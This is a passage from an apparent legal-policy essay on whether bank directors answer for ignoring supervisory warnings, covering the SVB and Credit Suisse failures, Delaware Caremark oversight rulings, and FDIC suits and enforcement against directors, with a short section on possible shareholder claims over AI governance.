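Drafts of the informal agreement went back and forth between the San Francisco Fed, two departments of the Federal Reserve in Washington and the California regulator. Drafting slowed further while officials considered whether to wait for the results of upcoming examinations. SVB failed before regulators delivered the agreement.

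The governance rating was delayed for a different reason. In late 2021 the new team was reluctant to overturn a satisfactory grade that other examiners had given only months before, and officials in Washington agreed to postpone the rating while the team collected more evidence. SVB was also still reporting strong profits, which made fixing its weak controls seem less urgent. Staff told the reviewers that since 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to prove their conclusions more thoroughly. During the same years, the Federal Reserve promised not to enforce guidance. However, the reviewers found no written policy that told examiners to hold back, and admitted that the effect on SVB was difficult to judge. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, described the review's conclusions about weakened supervision as its most interesting and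 "also the most nebulous".

Supervisors did impose one real penalty. In September 2022 the Federal Reserve notified SVB that it no longer counted as well managed and restricted it from some acquisitions, but did not tell the public. SVB's chief executive also sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, and officials there considered removing him as the bank's ratings fell. They kept him because his departure might have revealed the bank's condition to the market, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

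### Did SVB's directors know?

Most of SVB's directors probably did not know how exposed the bank was to interest rates, but this only partly excuses them. Members of the risk committee were told about the breaches, and the full board had approved a risk appetite statement that left out the measure SVB was failing. Supervisors had also told the directors in May 2022 that they were not pressing management hard enough for information.

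The directors knew about the governance problems because supervisors told them in person and in writing. The record contains little open disagreement. One director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth, which suggests that at least one person on the board thought the gap was normal. The decision on pay is the clearest case of directors knowing about a problem and choosing not to act. The compensation committee weighed the risk weaknesses against the danger of losing executives, and gave priority to keeping them.

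Most of the remaining evidence is consistent with delay. SVB began preparing for large-bank standards with consultants in 2020, but in August 2022 its managers were still presenting directors with a list of gaps. The Federal Reserve concluded that the board often treated findings as a compliance exercise, though supervisors had also set a slow pace. They required plans, not working controls, by August 31, and some of the stricter rules for large banks had not yet taken effect for SVB when it failed. By then the governance findings were nine months old and the new chief risk officer had been in the job for about three months.

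### The dispute over who was at fault

The Federal Reserve's reviewers listed SVB's board and management first among the causes of its failure. They also blamed supervisors for underestimating the bank's weaknesses and being slow to make it fix them, and policymakers in Washington for lowering standards after 2018. The inspector general also faulted the directors, but put more emphasis on what the examiners had missed. In June 2022, the Federal Reserve's own surveillance staff identified SVB as one of the banks with the largest unrealized losses. The examiners kept working on risk management processes and never carried out a full review of interest-rate risk, which they had scheduled for 2023.

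Jeremy Newell, a former Federal Reserve lawyer, gave the House testimony that criticized SVB's examiners for unranked and misdirected MRAs. He was then a senior fellow at the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, but testified in a personal capacity. In *Testimony of Jeremy R. Newell* (2023), he accepted that SVB's managers were mainly responsible for the failure, but supported his criticism of the examiners with a count of their findings. SVB had 31 open safety-and-soundness findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. By his count, 13 concerned information technology and security, six concerned liquidity and only one concerned interest rates. None of the 12 most urgent findings concerned interest rates.

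The lack of ranking can also give a board reason to address its oldest findings first, since bankers know that old findings can lead to lower ratings. SVB's oldest findings dealt with technology, so a board trying to comply could have worked hard on its list without dealing with the bonds.

The evidence supports Newell on interest rates. The draft agreement would have covered board oversight, risk management, technology, liquidity, outside suppliers and internal audit, but it had no separate item for interest rates. Even if supervisors had delivered it on time, it might not have directed the board to the bank's largest losses. His case is weaker on liquidity. In November 2021, supervisors found that SVB had underestimated how quickly its depositors could leave and had not tested its emergency funding. These weaknesses turned a fall in bond prices into a collapse. The governance findings were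 not a distraction either, since directors who never met the chief risk officer in private were less likely to hear about broken limits. But the supervisors wrote to those directors about committees, reporting and audit, and did not tell them that the bank's bonds were losing value.

Directors and supervisors therefore made the same mistake of focusing on the bank's procedures for managing risk while the risk itself grew. The directors' share of the blame is also a legal question, because the FDIC has sued former directors and officers of the bank.

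### Credit Suisse

The Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) published its own account of the Credit Suisse crisis on December 19, 2023. FINMA (2023) reported that between 2018 and 2022 it carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank and recorded 382 points that required action. It classed the risk as high or critical in 113 of those points.

FINMA also used formal powers far more often than SVB's supervisors did. From 2012 it opened 43 preliminary investigations into Credit Suisse, issued nine reprimands and filed 16 criminal complaints, according to Swissinfo. It completed eleven enforcement proceedings against the bank, about one a year, and three against individuals. It ordered capital and liquidity measures, restricted some of the bank's business and intervened in its governance and pay. In summer 2022 it told Credit Suisse to prepare for a crisis by getting ready to sell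 parts of the business, and later the whole bank.

These warnings did not prevent the collapse. According to Banking Dive, Thomas Hirschi, who led FINMA's crisis unit, said its actions had an effect but could not overcome the causes of the loss of confidence, including poor strategy execution and risk management. The law firm Loyens & Loeff notes in its summary of the account that the bank was still meeting its capital and liquidity requirements, but that those buffers could not contain the loss of confidence.

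The directors of Credit Suisse almost certainly knew that their supervisor considered the bank badly run. The supervisor had intervened in the bank's governance and pay, which the board could hardly have failed to notice, and had asked it to prepare the whole bank for sale, which concerns a board more than anyone. Some directors may still have lacked details of particular risks.

It is harder to tell whether the directors disagreed or delayed. Credit Suisse kept paying high bonuses in loss-making periods, according to Finance Magnates' *Credit Suisse Under Scrutiny*, and its large shareholders hardly used their influence over pay. The directors may have thought the supervisor was wrong about pay, or they may have feared losing staff, as SVB's compensation committee did. Hirschi's emphasis on execution suggests that the bank accepted the need for change but failed to carry it out. FINMA's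 totals do not settle the question because they count what the supervisor demanded, not how many of the 382 points the bank fixed.

FINMA concluded that it needed more power. It said that it had "exhausted its options and legal powers" and had limited influence over a bank's strategy and governance. It asked for the authority to impose fines, the option of publishing its enforcement proceedings regularly, and a regime that makes named senior managers accountable for their areas. The title of Liégeois (2023), *FINMA's admission of helplessness*, shows how this account could look to a Swiss legal commentator.

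FINMA had an interest in blaming the law after losing its second-largest bank. An outside review, by a Swiss parliamentary commission of inquiry that reported in December 2024, held the bank's directors and executives responsible after years of mismanagement, which supports FINMA. But the commission also criticized FINMA for granting Credit Suisse generous relief from capital requirements in 2017, so FINMA had not used every option it had. Still, Credit Suisse went through eleven proceedings in about a decade, which suggests that it could absorb each one without changing course. FINMA's case for stronger penalties therefore has some force, despite its interest in making it.

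SVB's supervisors hesitated to escalate, and the bank had little time between the first blunt warning and the run. FINMA escalated repeatedly at Credit Suisse over many years, and the result was still poor. Faster escalation might have helped at SVB, but Credit Suisse shows that formal proceedings do not by themselves change how a board runs a bank.

### What failures alone cannot show

Both cases involve banks that collapsed. Supervisors also warn banks that then fix the problem and stay in business, but nobody holds an inquiry into those cases. Newell told Congress that good supervision generally "succeeds quietly", while its failures are public.

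Suppose supervisors send a severe warning about governance to 100 banks. In one scenario, 95 boards fix the problem, and two of the other five banks fail. In another, only five boards fix the problem, and two of the other 95 banks fail. Investigators would write the same two reports in both scenarios, each about a board that neglected a warning, so readers could not tell from the reports alone whether boards usually act on warnings.

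Open supervisory findings are common among banks. A typical peer of SVB had roughly ten, about a third of SVB's total, and survived. SVB had also resolved some of its findings. The Federal Reserve had issued it 54 since 2019, including all 31 that were still open, which implies that the bank had closed the other 23. An open finding is therefore weak evidence that a board ignores its supervisor. The number, age and subject of the findings are better evidence, but outsiders cannot see any of them while a bank is operating.

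We also cannot tell from a bank's failure what would have happened if its board had obeyed. The Federal Reserve's reviewers thought that better emergency funding would probably not have saved SVB, though it could have made the failure more orderly. They also warned that it is hard to divide the blame among the directors, the supervisors and the economy based on one event. Hindsight makes this harder because, once a bank has failed, it is easy to pick out the warnings that turned out to matter from the many that did not.

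The published record on SVB is selective in a second way. The Federal Reserve released the examination documents related to the causes of the failure and withheld those on other subjects. Newell objected that outsiders therefore could not tell how much of the examiners' time had gone to the risks that caused the failure. The missing documents also make it harder to judge the board, because directors who seem slow to act on liquidity may have been busy satisfying examiners on something else.

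Research on whole populations of banks, such as the study of examiners' hours by Hirtle and colleagues, avoids part of this problem but does not show what the directors did. Banks that survived public scandals, such as Wells Fargo and Commonwealth Bank of Australia, provide some evidence of that, though their boards were scrutinized only because something had gone badly wrong.

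## Can shareholders sue directors who ignore guidance?

Supervisors had limited success in changing how the boards of SVB and Credit Suisse ran their banks. Shareholders have a stronger financial motive to punish a negligent board, and in Delaware they can sue its directors for damages, but they rarely succeed. Shareholders have to show that the directors knew they were failing in their duty, and judges have mostly found such knowledge where a company was breaking the law. In the leading cases, ignoring guidance has not been enough, though guidance can help prove what a board knew.

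### Who decides whether to sue

A claim against directors for harming the company belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. Shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit, must ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. The Delaware Supreme Court set the current test in *United Food v. Zuckerberg* (2021). Asking is futile if at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially because they profited from the misconduct, face a substantial likelihood of liability, or depend on someone in either position.

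Most shareholders in oversight cases argue that the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability, so the judge must assess the strength of the whole case at the outset. The complaint must contain specific facts, which the shareholders have to find without using the court's power to compel evidence. *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) reports that Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn confirmed this in a suit against Boeing's directors.

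### What counts as bad faith

The duty of oversight comes from a 1996 case about Caremark International, a health care company that had paid about $250 million to settle accusations that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. Chancellor William Allen of the Court of Chancery, which hears most Delaware disputes over company law, wrote that only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight would show bad faith. He thought a claim of failed oversight was possibly the hardest in corporate law for a plaintiff to win.

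In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court described two ways directors can fail in their oversight. They can completely fail to set up a reporting system, or they can set one up and consciously fail to monitor it. In both cases they must know that they are not doing their job. Shareholders had sued the directors of AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in penalties over its failure to report suspicious transactions. They lost because the court found that the directors had a reasonable system and no clear warning that it was failing.

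The court also placed oversight under the duty of loyalty, so exculpation does not cover it. A charter cannot excuse disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of law. If a bank has an exculpation clause and its directors are grossly careless in handling a stern letter from its supervisor, shareholders cannot collect damages from them without proving bad faith.

Under the leading definition, from *In re Walt Disney* (2006), directors act in bad faith if they pursue some purpose other than the company's interests, intend to break positive law, or intentionally ignore a known duty to act. A board that disregards guidance to save the company money usually does neither of the first two, so the shareholders' case depends on whether guidance can create a known duty.

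### Mission-critical risks

Oversight suits became much more common after *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), in which the Delaware Supreme Court revived a suit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries. The company's ice cream had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The justices considered food safety "mission critical" for an ice cream maker, yet the board had no committee or regular procedure for hearing about it. Managers had received warnings that never reached the directors. Blue Bell argued that it met food regulators' requirements and that inspectors visited its plants. The justices answered that this did not show any oversight by the board.

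In 2021 the Court of Chancery let a similar suit proceed against Boeing's directors. Two 737 MAX airliners had crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The shareholders alleged that the board had not monitored safety even after the first crash. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The company also agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety and to appoint at least three directors with relevant expertise.

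Both companies were subject to binding safety rules, so the judges did not have to decide whether the duty of oversight also covers a central risk that no law regulates. Banking guidance addresses many such risks.

### Business risk, industry standards and guidance

Citigroup's shareholders raised this question in 2009, after the bank lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages. They argued that its directors had ignored public signs that the market was collapsing. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the claim, writing that a court can almost never judge, with hindsight, whether directors evaluated a risk properly, and that letting such suits succeed would undermine the business judgment rule. His reasoning applies to many of the decisions that supervisors write guidance about, such as how much a bank should lend on property.

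Cybersecurity suits tested the same point against written standards. In 2018 Marriott discovered that hackers had breached the reservation system of Starwood, a hotel group it had bought in 2016, exposing the data of up to 500 million guests. Marriott's directors had learned in February 2017 that Starwood did not require its hotels to follow the payment card industry's security standard. In *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson* (2021), Vice Chancellor Will dismissed a shareholder suit over the breach. She wrote that card companies impose the standard by contract, and that knowingly falling short of a nonbinding standard is different from knowingly breaking the law.

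The shareholders also relied on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Marriott's lawyers answered that the FTC recommends particular security practices but requires only that companies be "reasonable". Will saw no need to settle the disagreement, because the shareholders had not alleged that the directors knew what the FTC required or that Marriott was violating it. A regulator's recommendation was therefore of little use to the shareholders unless they could show that the directors understood it to describe a legal obligation.

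Board oversight was worse at SolarWinds, a software company. Russian hackers hid malicious code in its updates, which reached up to 18,000 customers, and its shares lost almost 40 percent of their value. In the two years before the attack, one board committee heard one briefing on cybersecurity, and the full board never discussed the subject. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery still dismissed the shareholders' suit, *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (2022), because the company had a minimal reporting system and the shareholders hadn't shown that the directors ignored a clear warning.

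The shareholders' best document was 2018 guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. The SEC wrote that companies must have controls for disclosing cybersecurity risks, and that those controls work best when directors are informed about the risks. Glasscock held that the guidance did not establish positive law about how to manage the risks. He reached the same conclusion about a cybersecurity guide from the New York Stock Exchange, where SolarWinds was listed.

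Glasscock's ruling doesn't fully settle how much guidance can help shareholders. The SEC document was about disclosure, so it fit poorly with a claim about weak security. Glasscock also mentioned the SEC's and the exchange's work when he described cybersecurity as mission critical for online companies. Guidance may therefore help show that a risk is important enough to need a reporting system, even if departing from it breaks no law. He left open whether directors could ever be liable over business risk alone, though he could imagine it only in an extreme case. On appeal the shareholders argued that they did not need to show a violation of positive law, but the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in 2023.

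### When guidance shows what directors knew

The suit against the directors of Regions, a bank based in Alabama, shows how guidance can help shareholders. From August 2018 to July 2021, the bank charged overdraft fees to customers who had enough money when it approved a purchase but not when it processed the payment. In July 2018, the Federal Reserve had published a bulletin on unfair and deceptive overdraft practices. The directors discussed the bulletin in February 2019. That October, two board committees resolved to change how the bank processed payments because it was not following the bulletin.

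In November 2019 Jeffrey Lee, an in-house lawyer whom Regions had fired, sent the board a draft complaint. He alleged that the fees were illegal and that executives were keeping them in place until they found other revenue. The board hired a law firm to investigate, but the fees continued for another twenty months. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that the bank could have stopped sooner, and Regions agreed to refund $141 million and pay a $50 million penalty.

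Chancellor McCormick (2025), in *Brewer v. Turner*, let the suit proceed against thirteen current and former directors. She doubted that the bulletin was a red flag "standing alone", but thought Lee's complaint would have made its significance clear to the board. The directors argued that they had decided to change the practice and were merely slow to do so. McCormick answered that delay can be deliberate, and that directors who consciously put off ending a practice they know is illegal appear to be acting in bad faith.

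McCormick dismissed the claims against two directors who had retired in April 2019, after the board discussed the bulletin but before Lee's complaint arrived. This suggests that hearing about the guidance would not have been enough to put the other directors at risk, though the comparison is imperfect because the two had also missed the October decision to change the process. McCormick also did not treat earlier guidance from other agencies as a red flag, because nobody had alleged that it reached the board. That guidance could only support inferences from documents that had reached the board.

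In a later order on the Delaware Courts website, the court quoted the CFPB's finding that the bank's own compliance staff had recommended ending the fees promptly because regulators "have opined" on the legal risk. Staff advice like this is a likely way for guidance to gain legal weight, since an employee who cites guidance to explain why a practice is unlawful gives the directors a reason to think it is.

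The case is still at an early stage, and McCormick accepted that the directors might win. Lee had his own dispute with the bank, and the board had taken legal advice. McCormick refused to let the directors appeal immediately, according to *Chancellor Rules Bank Directors Who Didn’t Act on Illegal Overdraft Issue Face Liability* (2025), an article on a Delaware litigation website.

### Even binding orders may not be enough

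TransUnion's directors avoided serious trouble even though they knew that a regulator had accused their company of breaking a binding order, which would be surprising if only positive law counted. The credit reporting company had agreed in 2017 to a CFPB consent order about its advertising and billing. It submitted a compliance plan and waited for the agency's approval, which never came. In 2019 the CFPB told the company that it appeared to be violating the order, and management told the board.

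Vice Chancellor Will dismissed the suit in *In re TransUnion Derivative Stockholder Litigation* (2024). The dispute was over matters such as the text size of a disclaimer and the placement of a check box, and the company's lawyers had a reasonable argument. "Imperfect compliance is not bad faith," she wrote. According to the law firm Dechert's note *Delaware Court of Chancery Emphasizes the High Burden of Pleading Oversight Claim* (2024), even "inadequate, delayed or misguided" steps toward compliance weaken a claim against directors. TransUnion disagreed with its regulator about what the order meant, whereas Regions, according to the complaint, knew that its fees were illegal and kept them for the money.

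Glasscock had reached a similar result in *Oklahoma Firefighters Pension & Retirement System v. Michael L. Corbat*, a 2017 case about Citigroup. The shareholders had identified real red flags, and he accepted that the directors might have avoided losses by acting on them. He dismissed the claim because the facts did not suggest that the directors acted in bad faith.

The most recent test, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), was decided in August 2026, after a panel blew out of a Boeing jet over Portland, Oregon, in January 2024. The shareholders' complaint included 95 pages of warnings from board and committee papers. Zurn dismissed it because the papers showed management reporting problems and working on them. Some of the papers mentioned investigation letters and formal notices from the Federal Aviation Administration, but the shareholders had not shown that the directors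 knew what the notices were about. Zurn thought it would be perverse to treat thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty.

Suits that survive usually allege that directors knew the company was breaking a law or had no way of finding out. In September 2025 the Court of Chancery let most of a case proceed against former directors and officers of the drug maker Teligent over its compliance with drug safety rules (Bonadurer, *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*). A suit over fraud on the Zelle payment network failed because JPMorgan shareholders had no evidence that the bank had violated the electronic payments statute (Bloomberg Law, *JPMorgan, CEO Dimon Exit Zelle Fraud Claims Lawsuit in Delaware*, 2024).

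### Is a supervisor's finding a red flag?

None of these rulings was based on a matter requiring attention (MRA) alone, and an MRA is hard to classify as either positive law or guidance. Examiners use an MRA to tell one bank's directors to correct a particular weakness, so it looks much more like a known duty to act than general guidance does. Directors could reply that the OCC and FDIC do not treat failure to comply with an MRA, by itself, as an unsafe practice.

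The outcome may depend on how a judge describes a red flag. Will wrote in TransUnion that directors must have ignored obvious and material violations of law. Zurn quoted that passage in 2026, but also quoted an earlier opinion in which a red flag could show that the company was violating the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma". Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) likewise refers to illegality or impending damage to the company. On this broader view, a supervisor's warning of a likely collapse could count as a red flag even if the bank had broken no law.

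The OCC and FDIC may have accidentally strengthened that argument. Their 2026 rule ties most MRAs to expected financial harm, so each MRA will be better evidence that the board knew serious damage was possible.

SVB shows how hard the claim would still be to win. Delaware judges require a red flag to resemble the harm that followed, and the bank's directors could argue that the May 2022 letter about governance did not warn them of bond losses or a run. The November 2021 findings on liquidity are a much closer match, but SVB had built a better stress test in response. Shareholders would have to show that the board knew this response was inadequate and consciously chose not to fix it.

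This focus on knowledge could tempt directors to avoid learning too much, because guidance that never reached the Regions board could not be a red flag. *Marchand* limits that temptation, since directors can be liable for setting up no reporting system on a central risk. The 2026 Boeing ruling limits it further by protecting boards that receive a great deal of bad news and act on it. The law firm Debevoise advises boards to assign responsibility for mission-critical risks and record how they responded. A board could follow that advice carefully and still make poor decisions about the risk, as SVB's directors did when they focused on procedures.

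### What shareholders can see

Shareholders have to show what directors knew before a court will let them question anyone, so they rely on a Delaware statute that allows them to inspect company records. Katherine Brewer, the individual shareholder who sued Regions' directors, obtained about 20,000 pages this way, but the bank had blacked out most of the law firm's memorandum on the overdraft fees. Brewer could fill part of the gap with the CFPB's public consent order, which described how the bank had delayed.

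Shareholders of a bank that has received only private findings have no public document to cite, and the secrecy of bank examinations still applies when they inspect the bank's records. They therefore usually cannot get the strongest evidence that a board ignored its supervisor. If that evidence comes out because the bank fails, the FDIC generally takes over the bank's claims against its directors.

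Delaware further narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. The statute now limits most inspections to a list of formal records, including the charter, board and committee minutes, papers given to the board, and recent annual accounts. Shareholders must describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity. To get anything else, such as emails, they must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary. If a company has no minutes or board papers, the court can order it to produce their equivalent.

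The change probably does less harm to suits over ignored warnings than to other suits. The documents that mattered most in the Regions case were minutes and papers sent to directors, which remain on the list. But shareholders will find it harder to show that executives discussed a warning among themselves and told directors about it informally. Company lawyers also write minutes carefully, so the minutes may omit a board's real reasons for putting off a repair.

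Texas went further in May 2025 with a law that lets listed companies incorporated there set a minimum stake of up to 3 percent for shareholders bringing a derivative suit. Tesla, which had moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas the year before, adopted the 3 percent minimum within days. That stake was then worth more than $30 billion. A small shareholder like Brewer could not meet such a requirement at any large company.

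### Does the threat of a suit change how boards behave?

Economists have studied the threat of suits by looking at laws that weakened it. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 American states adopted universal demand laws, which require shareholders to ask the board to sue before they can bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, even if asking is futile. Boards rarely agree to sue their own members, so the laws made derivative suits much harder to bring. Because states adopted the laws in different years, economists can compare companies in states that had just changed the rule with companies elsewhere.

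In *Governance by Litigation*, Ian Appel found that after states adopted universal demand laws, which make it harder for shareholders to sue directors, companies added more provisions that protect managers from shareholders, such as rules that let investors replace only some of the directors each year. This suggests that the threat of suits had been restraining boards. Lin, Liu and Manso found in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* (2021) that affected companies also became more innovative, so the threat may have discouraged some worthwhile risks too. Neither study shows whether the laws made boards slower to fix weaknesses that a regulator had identified. Delaware, where most large companies are incorporated, never adopted a universal demand law.

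Boeing is a more direct example, though only one case. After the 2021 settlement, its new safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the directors discussed airplane safety at every board meeting. The suit clearly changed what the board did, but changes in the factories were harder to see. In 2023 managers told the board that workers were still wrongly certifying completed steps about as often as in 2021, despite new training. The workers who repaired the panel that later blew out did not put its bolts back and left no record of removing them.

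Suits over the duty of oversight have produced large payments but few trial rulings. On July 16, 2025, a trial opened in an $8 billion suit against directors and officers of Meta. Yehonatan Shiman, writing on Columbia Law School's corporate law blog, calls it perhaps the first trial of a Caremark (duty of oversight) claim involving a public company director. The shareholders alleged that the defendants had let the company, then Facebook, violate a 2012 FTC order on users' privacy. The claimed losses included the $5 billion penalty the company paid in 2019. The defendants settled on the second day and later agreed to pay $190 million, so no judge ruled on whether they had acted in bad faith.

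The Meta case also began with a binding order. A board can reasonably conclude that ignoring guidance carries little legal risk until the same issue becomes an alleged violation of law. The risk then rises quickly, and directors find it harder to explain records showing that they had known about the guidance for years.

### Suits over AI oversight

In May, Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) wrote in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim over AI risk. In June, lawyers at the firm Akerman similarly wrote in Law360's *Operational AI Washing* that there were no final decisions on AI governance failures.

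The cybersecurity cases are the closest precedents, and they favor directors. A frontier AI developer that ignored a voluntary safety framework would closely resemble SolarWinds, which had departed from a stock exchange's guide. Shareholders would have a better claim if the directors knew that the company was violating one of the new AI statutes. They could also rely on *Marchand* if the board had no system for learning about dangerous models, since safety is arguably as central to an AI developer as food safety was to the ice cream maker Blue Bell.

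Breaking the voluntary commitment of September 2026 would not in itself violate positive law. But if developers keep it, their directors will receive more risk reports, which may later show what the directors knew.

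## Can public authorities hold directors personally responsible?

Shareholders usually lose suits over board oversight because they cannot show what the directors knew. Public authorities have often seen regulators' private findings, and some of them can punish individuals directly. In the United States, the FDIC can sue the directors of a failed bank, and supervisors can fine people at open banks or ban them from the industry. Britain and Australia also require banks to name in advance the person accountable for each part of the business. None of these powers makes a director liable merely for departing from guidance.

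### Suits after a bank fails

When an insured bank fails, the FDIC usually becomes its receiver, which means it takes over the bank's property and legal claims and pays its creditors. The legal claims include any the bank had against its own directors and officers. Unlike a shareholder, the FDIC therefore doesn't need the board's permission to sue, and it already has the bank's internal records.

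The FDIC also has less to prove than Delaware shareholders, who generally need to show bad faith because exculpation protects directors who were only careless. Under section 11(k) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, no state can shield the directors of a failed bank from an FDIC suit for gross negligence. States may be stricter, and many allow suits for ordinary negligence, according to *Legal Claims and Administrative Enforcement Proceedings* (Arni, Butler and colleagues, 2022), a history by FDIC staff.

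The FDIC used this power often after the 2008 crisis. It pursued directors and officers at 207 of the 539 banks that failed between 2007 and 2020, or 38 percent. It filed 111 lawsuits and settled many other claims without suing. By the end of 2020 it had resolved 204 of the claims and recovered about $1.3 billion, an average of $6.5 million per claim.

Only three of those cases reached a verdict, and the FDIC won all three. A jury awarded it $168.8 million over 66 badly judged loans that IndyMac, a California lender, had made to property developers, though the FDIC later settled for about $42 million. At Buckhead Bank in Georgia, members of the loan committee were held liable for $5 million. At Butte Community Bank in California, the defendants had drained the bank's capital by paying dividends to themselves and other shareholders.

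Most of the FDIC's claims against directors and officers concern loans or other transactions that broke the bank's own policies. Board-approved policies therefore often matter more in these suits than supervisors' published guidance. It is easier to prove that a director voted for a loan outside limits the board itself chose than that the director failed to follow general advice.

Insurers paid most of the money. Arni and colleagues could trace just over $114 million to the defendants' personal assets, about 9 percent of the total. But a few people paid a great deal. In the R-G Premier Bank settlement, $20.8 million of the $28.8 million came from personal assets.

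The FDIC sues only if a claim is sound and likely to recover more than it costs, so critics suspected that it was simply pursuing banks with generous insurance. *Why Does the FDIC Sue?* (Koch and Okamura, 2016) tested this on 408 commercial bank failures between 2007 and mid-2012, 161 of which led to a suit or settlement. It compared the banks' accounts over the three years before failure, using ratios from the "director's dozen", a list of warning signs the FDIC teaches new directors.

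Banks whose directors faced claims had generally grown faster than other failing banks and relied more on funding other than ordinary deposits. They had also looked healthier until about a year before they failed, partly because they were slow to recognize bad loans. Directors of larger banks, and of banks that cost the insurance fund more, were also more likely to face claims, so money influenced the FDIC's choices. But risk-taking still predicted a claim after Koch and Okamura controlled for size and losses.

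No law obliges directors to watch the director's dozen, but some of its ratios help predict whom the FDIC will sue if the bank fails, which gives directors a reason to take that guidance seriously. The ratios are less useful as a warning to the board of an open bank, because the failed banks that faced claims had higher capital and better returns than those that didn't, and these are also signs of a healthy bank.

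### The suit against SVB's directors

On January 16, 2025, the FDIC sued six former officers and eleven former directors of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) over what it said were billions of dollars in losses. The D&O Diary's *FDIC Files Liability Action Against Former SVB Executives* (2025) describes the three main accusations. The officers and seven of the directors allegedly let the bank buy too many long-term securities in 2021 and then remove its protection against rising interest rates. The FDIC also blames five officers and ten directors for a $294 million dividend that the bank paid to its parent company less than three months before it failed.

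The FDIC accuses all seventeen of gross negligence and breach of fiduciary duty, and the officers of ordinary negligence as well. It alleges that they "ignored clear warnings of risk", including repeated breaches of the bank's own limits on interest-rate risk. These warnings relate more directly to the harm than the supervisors' letter about governance does, because the limits measured the risk that materialized.

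In October 2025, Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the FDIC's lawsuit over Silicon Valley Bank's failure (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank’s Failure*, 2025). The case was still pending on August 31, 2026 (Stempel, *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse*, 2026). It appears to be the FDIC's only open suit against bank directors and officers. One such case was pending at the end of 2025, a year in which two small banks failed (Coates, *Professional Liability Annual Report for 2025*, 2026).

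A related case has already gone to trial. SVB's parent company had about $1.9 billion on deposit at the bank when it failed, and sued the FDIC to get the money back. A trust later took over the claim, and in 2025 the two sides agreed to set its value at $1.71 billion. The FDIC argued that people working for the parent had cost the bank more than that. On August 28, 2026, Judge Beth Labson Freeman agreed and let the FDIC keep the money.

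Legge's *Court Finds FDIC-R Entitled to Fully Offset SVB Financial Trust’s $1.71B Deposit* describes the 206-page decision in detail. Freeman found that the officers kept buying long-term securities in 2021 although they knew the bank was over its limit and the purchases would worsen the breach. She accepted an estimate that the bank lost at least $4.52 billion as a result. The officers testified that they had doubted the model behind the limit, and she dismissed this as an excuse. They also said they had followed outside advisers, but she found they had repeatedly done the opposite of what the advisers recommended.

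Freeman found that the finance, risk and compensation committees knew about the continuous breaches and failed to challenge management, and that the compensation committee encouraged risk by tying pay to the company's performance and share price. The Federal Reserve's review found only that the risk committee had received reports of the breaches. But Freeman held that the directors had not been grossly negligent in approving the December 2022 dividend, because it resumed an earlier policy and stayed within the bank's limits.

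The directors were not parties to that case, so her findings do not determine their liability. Her view of the committees should encourage the FDIC, but her view of the dividend weakens one of its three accusations. The FDIC also had an easier task at that trial than it will have against the directors, because it could win by proving that officers were negligent and that the parent company was responsible for them.

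The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting FDIC's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (February 2026) confirmed that the state's business judgment rule protects directors but not officers, who are liable for ordinary negligence. The trust had argued that California would follow Delaware, where it said courts had recently given officers similar protection, but the court was not persuaded. An officer who makes a bad investment is therefore easier to sue in California than a director who fails to stop it.

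Even a complete win would not recover billions from seventeen people. The D&O Diary reported that the bank had $210 million in insurance for directors and officers, and that earlier lawsuits were already using it up. According to Law360's *SVB's CEO Was Paid Millions As Risk Rating Slid, Judge Told*, the chief executive testified at the parent company's trial that he had received multimillion-dollar payouts and sold nearly $30 million in stock while regulators were downgrading the bank's risk management. His wealth would cover only a small part of the claimed losses.

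### Fines and bans

Section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act lets supervisors act against individuals without waiting for a bank to fail. They can impose money penalties and ban people from banking for life. To ban someone, they must show misconduct that caused or was likely to cause a loss to the bank, enriched the person or harmed depositors. They must also show personal dishonesty or a "willful or continuing disregard" for the bank's safety.

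Under the FDIC's *Formal and Informal Enforcement Actions Manual* (2022), a person can commit misconduct by violating a law, a final cease-and-desist order, a written agreement with the regulator or a written condition attached to an approval, by engaging in unsafe practices, or by breaching a fiduciary duty. The list does not include departing from guidance or ignoring an MRA. A director who ignored an MRA would be at risk only if the practice behind it was unsafe or breached another duty, though a record of repeated warnings would help supervisors prove continuing disregard.

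Between 2008 and 2014 the FDIC issued 647 bans and 987 money penalties, according to Arni and colleagues. Most of the people and banks agreed to the orders without a hearing. The totals don't show how much risk an outside director faces, because they include penalties against banks and action against employees and executives. The bans generally concerned commercial property loans or self-dealing, so most were probably unrelated to a board neglecting its supervisor's advice.

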